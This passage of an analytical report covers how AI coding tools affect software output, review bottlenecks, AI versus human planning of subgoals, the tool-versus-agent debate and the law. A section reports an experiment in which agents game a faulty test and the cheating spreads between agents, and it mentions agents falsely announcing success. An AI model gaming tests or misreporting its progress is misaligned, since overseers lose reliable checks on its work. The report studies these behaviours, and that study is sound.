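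These results can all be true. Demirer and colleagues measured developers who had adopted the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used them. He and colleagues had no data on completed tasks or releases, so their study can't show whether doubling the number of pull requests also doubled the amount of useful software.

The company also handled review differently from the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data, where changes queued for longer and drew more comments. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while its number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. More changes got through partly because humans reviewed a smaller share of them, down from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose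 from 19% to 84%.

### The economics of bottlenecks

Two tasks are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Drafting and review are complements because a draft that nobody reviews can't go live, and a reviewer with no drafts has nothing to do. In the strictest case,

finished changes = the smaller of (changes drafted) and (changes reviewed)

People draft and review different changes at the same time, so the slower activity limits how quickly changes are finished. Amdahl's law doesn't fit this case because it adds up the time taken by each step of a single project.

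Suppose the shop's team works 160 hours a week. Each change takes six hours to draft and two to review, so the team finishes 20 changes a week, spending 120 hours on drafting and 40 on review. Then an AI halves the drafting time.

| Situation | Drafting, hours per change | Review, hours per change | Finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| With AI, same hours for review | 3 | 2 | 20 |
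| With AI, team moves hours to review | 3 | 2 | 32 |
| The same, but drafts are worse | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Worse drafts, same hours for review | 3 | 3 | 13 |

If the team moves no hours to review, it drafts 40 changes a week, finishes 20 and adds the other 20 to the queue. Moving 24 hours a week from drafting to review raises output by 60%. If each AI draft needs an extra hour of review, the gain falls to 33%. If only the original reviewers may also approve those drafts, the team finishes fewer changes than it did before AI.

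Real tasks are rarely such strict complements. A reviewer can skim, and a clear draft can save some of the reviewer's time. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before with further effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the later effort stays the same, output at the later stage grows by a factor of

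[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25. With that σ and a θ of 0.5, doubling the number of drafts raises finished work by 21%. Ten times as many drafts raise it by 26%, which is the most that any number of drafts can raise it. If σ were 1, ten times as many drafts would more than triple finished work.

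The model also implies that AI helps more late in the process than early. An improvement in coding shrinks at every later stage, so it adds less finished software than an equal improvement in preparing releases, which is the last stage.

The figure of 0.25 depends on treating software as a chain of separate stages. The blog post *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) calls this picture superficial but accepts that it reveals human gatekeeping at the later stages. Counting releases can also understate progress, because a team that releases on the first of every month would show no gain, however much it added each time. The formula assumes that human effort in the later stages stays fixed, but people can move from drafting to review, as they did at the example shop.

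### Where the extra code gets stuck

Review can hold back output for several reasons, each calling for a different remedy. The simplest is that there is too much code to review. If pull requests rise by a third and review hours don't, changes will wait longer even if every draft is as good as before. The longer waits at the firms studied by Chen and Stratton and the doubled load at the company studied by He and colleagues fit this explanation.

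But reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms also commented more and sent back a larger share of changes. A larger volume alone shouldn't cause either, because busy people have less time for both. Larger changes can't explain much of the increase, since the number of lines per pull request grew by only about 6%. The most natural explanation is that the drafts got worse, though reviewers may also have read code more suspiciously because they knew an AI had written it.

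The evidence for worse drafts is weaker at the company that set the target. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to merge after first review. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss but didn't ask for more rework.

Approval rules could cause the same delays. Woodruff mentions an engineer whose company had outages from AI-written code and now required a senior colleague to approve all of it. The engineer was one of 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed. Such a rule lengthens the queue even if the drafts are good and other colleagues have time to review them. Firms without a rule may still have few suitable reviewers, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Measuring the effect of approval rules would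 require data on firms that changed them at different times.

A firm may also have too few things worth building. If so, reviewers would have spare time, or the firm would finish products that nobody wanted. The longer review queues make spare time unlikely at most of Chen and Stratton's firms, though a queue can be full of changes that hardly matter. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that employment of software developers has reached record levels, so employers apparently still want more software. Employment levels are weak evidence, however, of whether the extra projects are worth building.

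The best evidence for a shortage of good ideas comes from four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Developers may have built things that few people wanted, built them badly, or built good apps that users hadn't found yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't include software that companies build for their own use.

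Of these causes, only a shortage of worthwhile projects is a failure of planning. The others concern checking, so a company that replaced its human planners with AI would still have the same queue for review. Planning and checking problems are harder to separate in practice, because a vague specification also produces drafts that reviewers send back. Neither the reviewers' comments nor the waiting times show whether the AI or its instructions were at fault.

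An analysis that Willison quoted in June identifies three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code and the business that both require. That understanding may be the hardest to expand, because a firm can assign more reviewers within a week, but they may need months to learn an unfamiliar system.

### Whether firms need time to reorganize

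Defenders of AI's value to firms can reply that the companies in these studies were still adapting to it. He et al. compare this change with the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganized their work and taught people new skills. At the company they studied, the effect on pull requests also grew with experience. The number of pull requests was about 1.5 times the earlier level three months after a developer adopted AI, and about twice that level after nine months.

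Chen and Stratton's revision gives this reply some support. According to Woodruff, they estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. A similar shift raised the example team's output from 20 changes to 32. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing. Firms have therefore begun to reorganize, and the newer data show the first sign of a rise in finished work.

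Individual firms report larger improvements. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* describes how Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, had three teams use agents at every step from research to testing. Pull request time fell by a factor of 3.4. McKinsey advises companies on such changes, and the teams that went first may not be typical of the rest.

Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes an automated operation that produces about 50 pull requests a day. Cate found and finished work that had stalled near completion, temporarily stopped adding new tasks, and began writing specifications for large features, which a person reviews before coding starts. November's output was on course to be roughly double that of September or October. This is one person's account, without a comparison group, but the improvement came partly from better planning and specification,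 which the firm studies hardly measure.

Data from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, suggest that fixing the drafts is not enough to speed up delivery. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an earlier CircleCI analysis in which automated testing and build activity rose by 59%, while activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. The success rate of builds had dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that by August 2026 success rates on the main version had recovered and teams were repairing failures sooner, but most were still not delivering software any faster. They had more unfinished work, which fits a shortage of human attention better than it fits broken code.

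The company that He and colleagues studied is the best-documented case of a firm that changed its review process, but the new process did not make careful review faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of code changes that received a written comment from a human took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all code changes recovered because the company sent more of them through AI review and automatic approval.

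Chen and Stratton's revised paper estimates how much firms could gain by speeding up review. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. These projections depend on trends continuing for five years. Woodruff worries that firms will respond to such numbers by loosening review instead of improving it. Approval times fall either way, so a manager who watches only those times can't tell which has happened.

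## What changes when AI chooses the subgoals

The online shop could keep its developer and hand most of the planning to AI. An AI could draft all the subgoals for the download feature and wait for the developer to approve them. Alternatively, an AI planner could take the goal from the developer and pass subgoals to AI workers, or one agent could plan and build the feature. In each case the developer still sets the goal but no longer makes a decision for each of the 40 subgoals.

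### Plans that a person approves

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how approval works in one coding agent. A separate planning agent, which can read the project but not change it, writes a plan covering the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result. The developer reviews the plan, and the main agent works through it. If a failed test reveals a deeper problem, the main agent can request a revised plan. If the developer doesn't review the revised plan, the agent may follow a plan nobody approved.

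Approval takes little of the developer's time, but people don't reliably improve the plans they see. In the experiment on everyday tasks such as booking flights, He and colleagues found that editing made the AI's plans slightly worse on average. Even when the researchers excluded every plan that editing had worsened, people who edited the plan and supervised its execution got only 58% of results right, compared with 54% for people who left everything to the agent.

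A human-written plan can help much more. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours each on average. In some runs the agent planned for itself, and in others it received a human plan that contained no code. In other runs it could ask a person for guidance up to three times, or retry after seeing which tests had failed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average running time.

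| Arrangement | Codex with GPT-5.3 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans alone | 15% (9 minutes) | 17% (18 minutes) |
| Agent plans alone and retries after failed tests | 40% (27 minutes) | 55% (44 minutes) |
| Human plan | 42% (11 minutes) | 58% (15 minutes) |
| Human guidance on request | 45% (26 minutes) | 58% (40 minutes) |
| Human plan and guidance | 50% (22 minutes) | 62% (35 minutes) |

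The human plan roughly tripled the success rate, but retrying without a plan did almost as well. Retrying took more than twice as long and needed tests that could show what was wrong, which new features often lack. The study probably overstates how much human planners help, because Feng and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier version of Codex had struggled with, and they had a worked solution to each. Both models are also from early 2026, and newer ones may plan better.

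### Cursor's AI planners

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has tested what happens when AI does nearly all the planning. The main goal was to build a web browser from scratch. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin reported the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and gave a fuller account a month later in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

A single agent lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Lin then let agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also chose small, safe changes over hard problems.

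In the version that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal. It writes no code and hands parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker completes one task without information about the larger system, then sends its planner a report that includes concerns and anything it did differently. Cursor therefore used its workers much like the short-horizon workers in the planning loop, except that other AIs chose their subgoals.

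This system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once. People still chose the goal, the models and the rules that coordinated the agents, and they rewrote the instructions between runs. The agents used outside code libraries until the instructions banned specific ones, and neglected the browser's speed until Lin's team set time limits.

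The first, simpler browser had a design that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blamed the initial specification, which the agents had followed to the end. A person's instructions therefore limited the plan, even though AI had chosen every subgoal.

Outside assessments of the browser are mixed. In mid-January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) cited failing automatic checks and reports of dozens of compiler errors. Some errors were a deliberate trade-off, because requiring every commit to be correct had slowed the whole system. A few days later, after Cursor added build instructions, Willison (2026) got the browser running. His post, also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that it displayed pages legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious glitches.

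Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated more than 3 million lines of code at 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The firm has an interest in finding problems because it sells the software that produced these scores. Cursor also never meant the browser for production. But the rating matters if people will have to take over code that AI planned.

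Willison (2026) later described another browser project, in which one engineer directing one agent produced "a very solid basic renderer" in three days and 20,000 lines of code. The two browsers may differ in what they can do, so this is not a fair comparison. It does show that the numbers of agents and lines of code are poor measures of how much AI planners add.

Human review can also become a bottleneck again when the agents finish. In another Cursor experiment, an agent system spent over three weeks moving the company's editor from one programming framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The result passed early checks but still needed careful review. Reading the added lines alone would take 111 to 222 hours at the 20 to 40 lines a minute that Long and colleagues cited for a focused reader.

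### OpenAI's agent-written product

People kept more of the planning at OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside the company have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that it took a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken, but no other team built it by hand for comparison.

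An engineer described each task. Codex wrote the code, obtained reviews from other agents and revised its work until they approved it. Engineers could review the changes but didn't have to. They still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results. This arrangement is closer to the planning loop with large subgoals than to Cursor's week without intervention. It is evidence that a company can keep human planners and still produce software quickly.

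The team had to do more than write instructions. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear structure. Human testing then became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave Codex access to the product's interface and logs. Codex also copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote general rules and had agents look for violations. Lopopolo does not yet know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

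A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, concludes that such systems should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. At OpenAI, humans focused on choosing the work and judging the outcome.

### The argument that agents will win

Companies may drop human planning if their competitors do, even if it works well. Much of the debate about this concerns "tool AI", which gives people information and lets them decide how to act, as a map program does when it suggests a route. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would probably take this form by default. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that agents, which act for themselves, would outcompete tools for two reasons.

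Gwern argues that economic pressure favors replacing the human planner. Customers want results, so a car that drives them to their destination is worth more to them than a good map. By Amdahl's law, the human step also causes a growing share of the delay as the rest of the process gets faster. At some point, replacing the person becomes worthwhile even if the AI makes worse decisions, because it is so much faster or cheaper. Firms and armies that keep the person then lose to rivals that have switched to AI.

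This pressure grows as the workers get faster. At the shop, the 40 subgoals take 30 hours with a human planner and 20 with an equally good AI planner that makes every decision instantly, so a competitor that drops the human planner is 1.5 times as fast. If the workers become ten times as fast, the times fall to 12 hours and 2 hours, and the competitor is six times as fast.

The other argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It should often be better, because acting helps it learn and think. It can choose which data to study, run an experiment when it lacks information, or spend longer on a hard question. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can likewise reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed design.

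This proof compares the best possible systems and assumes that an agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It doesn't show that a particular agent will hold back when it should, and it leaves out safety. It also applies only partly to the planning loop, because the worker can already act within each subgoal. While writing the shop's query, for example, the AI can choose which files to read, run tests and think for longer. It just can't choose what to do next when a human does the planning, so the argument about speed is stronger here than the one about intelligence.

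Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents may specialize instead of competing. Barak thought most of a model's intelligence came from learning to predict huge amounts of existing text, which involves no action in the world. In an agent built on GPT-4, this predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation, and a thin extra layer would turn it into an agent. Barak conceded that restricting AI to being a tool might reduce its economic benefits, and did not claim that humans must always stay in the loop.

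The 99.9% figure describes models from several years ago, and AI companies have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Even if Barak is right about where intelligence comes from, a company can attach a planner to the predictor. Specialization therefore gives little reason to expect people to keep choosing the subgoals. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning language models into agents as fast as they could.

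### Who gains from autonomous AI

Ide and Talamàs (2023) built an economic model of this choice in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. People work on problems of varying difficulty and solve those their knowledge covers. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but answering takes that person's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and reserve experts for hard problems.

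Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. Autonomous AI can both work on problems and give advice, whereas non-autonomous AI can only advise. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because people don't have enough questions to use all the computing power when AI can only advise.

Suppose ten people each have knowledge of 0.3, meaning they can solve three problems in ten, and there is enough computing power for 100 AI agents with knowledge of 0.6. Answering a question takes an agent half as long as working on a problem. With AI advice, the ten people solve six problems instead of three. They ask seven questions, which occupy 3.5 of the agents. If the other 96.5 can also work on problems, they solve about 58 more.

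| | No AI | AI only advises | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 3 | 6 | 63.9 |
| Income per person | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Income of the owners of the computers | none | 0 | 60 |

People earn less in the last column because advice is no longer free. An AI agent that answers questions could be solving problems instead, so firms have to pay for its time. An expert with knowledge of 0.9 would instead prefer autonomous AI, because the expert could supervise five agents and earn 1.5 after paying for them, compared with 0.9 in an economy where AI could only advise.

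Ide and Talamàs prove the same pattern more generally. The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only advise, while the most knowledgeable do better when it is autonomous. Autonomous AI with modest abilities can leave the least knowledgeable worse off than they would be without AI, because it competes with them for routine work. Limiting autonomy therefore reduces inequality, but it also reduces total output.

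The size of the gap in the table depends on assuming there is always another problem worth solving. The studies of software firms found that review, and perhaps demand, limited how much extra code was useful. The model also leaves out harmful mistakes, since an unsolved problem produces nothing. The workers in the planning loop fall between the model's two kinds of AI, because they do the work themselves but need a person to assign it. Once that person's time is full, additional computing power goes unused here too.

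### Fewer chances to notice a wrong goal

The planning loop gives the developer a chance to notice a mistake after every subgoal. Suppose the AI makes a false assumption somewhere in the 40 subgoals, and each review has an even chance of exposing it. The AI will complete one more subgoal on average before the developer notices. If the developer reviews only the finished feature, the AI will have built about 20 subgoals on the mistake, on average. In practice, a developer who misses a mistake once is more likely to miss it again, but even a poor reviewer would usually find it sooner by looking more often.

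AI planners can also detect problems, and Cursor's planners received a report after every task. They are less likely to detect that the goal was wrong, because they measure progress against the instructions that set it. A company might train an AI planner on whether its projects succeed, which would bring back the long-horizon rewards that MONA removes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

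When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

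These results don't show how often cheating starts in real projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a faulty test. The results also depend on the model. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The planning loop offers some protection, because a worker that sees only its own subgoal can't copy a teammate's trick. Limited context makes workers miss things that matter to later steps, but here it is an advantage. Workers that share a codebase can still pass on bad habits, as Codex did when it copied poor patterns. Starting afresh with a new agent also helps. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with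 only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

A human planner can also correct the test, which none of Vaid's agents could do. But a planner who accepts code because it passes the tests would spread the cheat just as the automatic check did. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A company could do this with or without human planners.

### Rules, liability and agreements

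Gwern accepted that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents. However, most existing rules require a person to oversee or make particular decisions, but not to plan the work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can understand, override and stop them. A company could let an AI planner choose every subgoal and still comply, and most ordinary software projects aren't high-risk under the Act.

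EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off. California goes further for health insurance by requiring a qualified health professional to decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An AI could still plan all the work that leads up to that decision.

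Where decisions have to be very fast, regulators have relied on automatic limits. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires stockbrokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. People choose the limits, and nobody has to approve each trade.

Liability works differently, because it makes companies pay for harm without specifying who should plan. For products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, makers of defective software, including AI, will be liable for injuries and some other losses even if they were not negligent. A company would then have a financial reason to keep human planners if

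(reduction in the chance of harm) × (damages) > (cost of human planning)

If human planning costs $1,000 per project and a serious error would cost $50,000 in damages, the planning has to lower the chance of that error by at least two percentage points to break even. Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, since a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Supporters of short horizons worry most about these cases.

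Companies could agree to keep human planners, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and would gain more as AI got faster. Competition law in many countries also restricts agreements between rivals that limit output. A legal requirement avoids some of these problems because it binds everyone in the market. The United States, for example, requires at least two pilots on every airliner, even if the airline thinks one would be enough. But a rule requiring human planners would be much harder to check, because an inspector can count pilots but can't easily tell whether a person chose a subgoal or copied it from an AI's suggestion.

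A law could instead list the decisions that a person must make, such as deleting customer data, changing the goal or giving agents access to a live system. If four of the shop's 40 subgoals needed such a decision, at 15 minutes each, the project would take 21 hours instead of 30, or 3 instead of 12 with the faster AI. A company would have much less reason to evade this law than a law that required human planning throughout. But AI would then choose the other 36 subgoals, so it would do most of the long-range planning that supporters wanted to keep with people.
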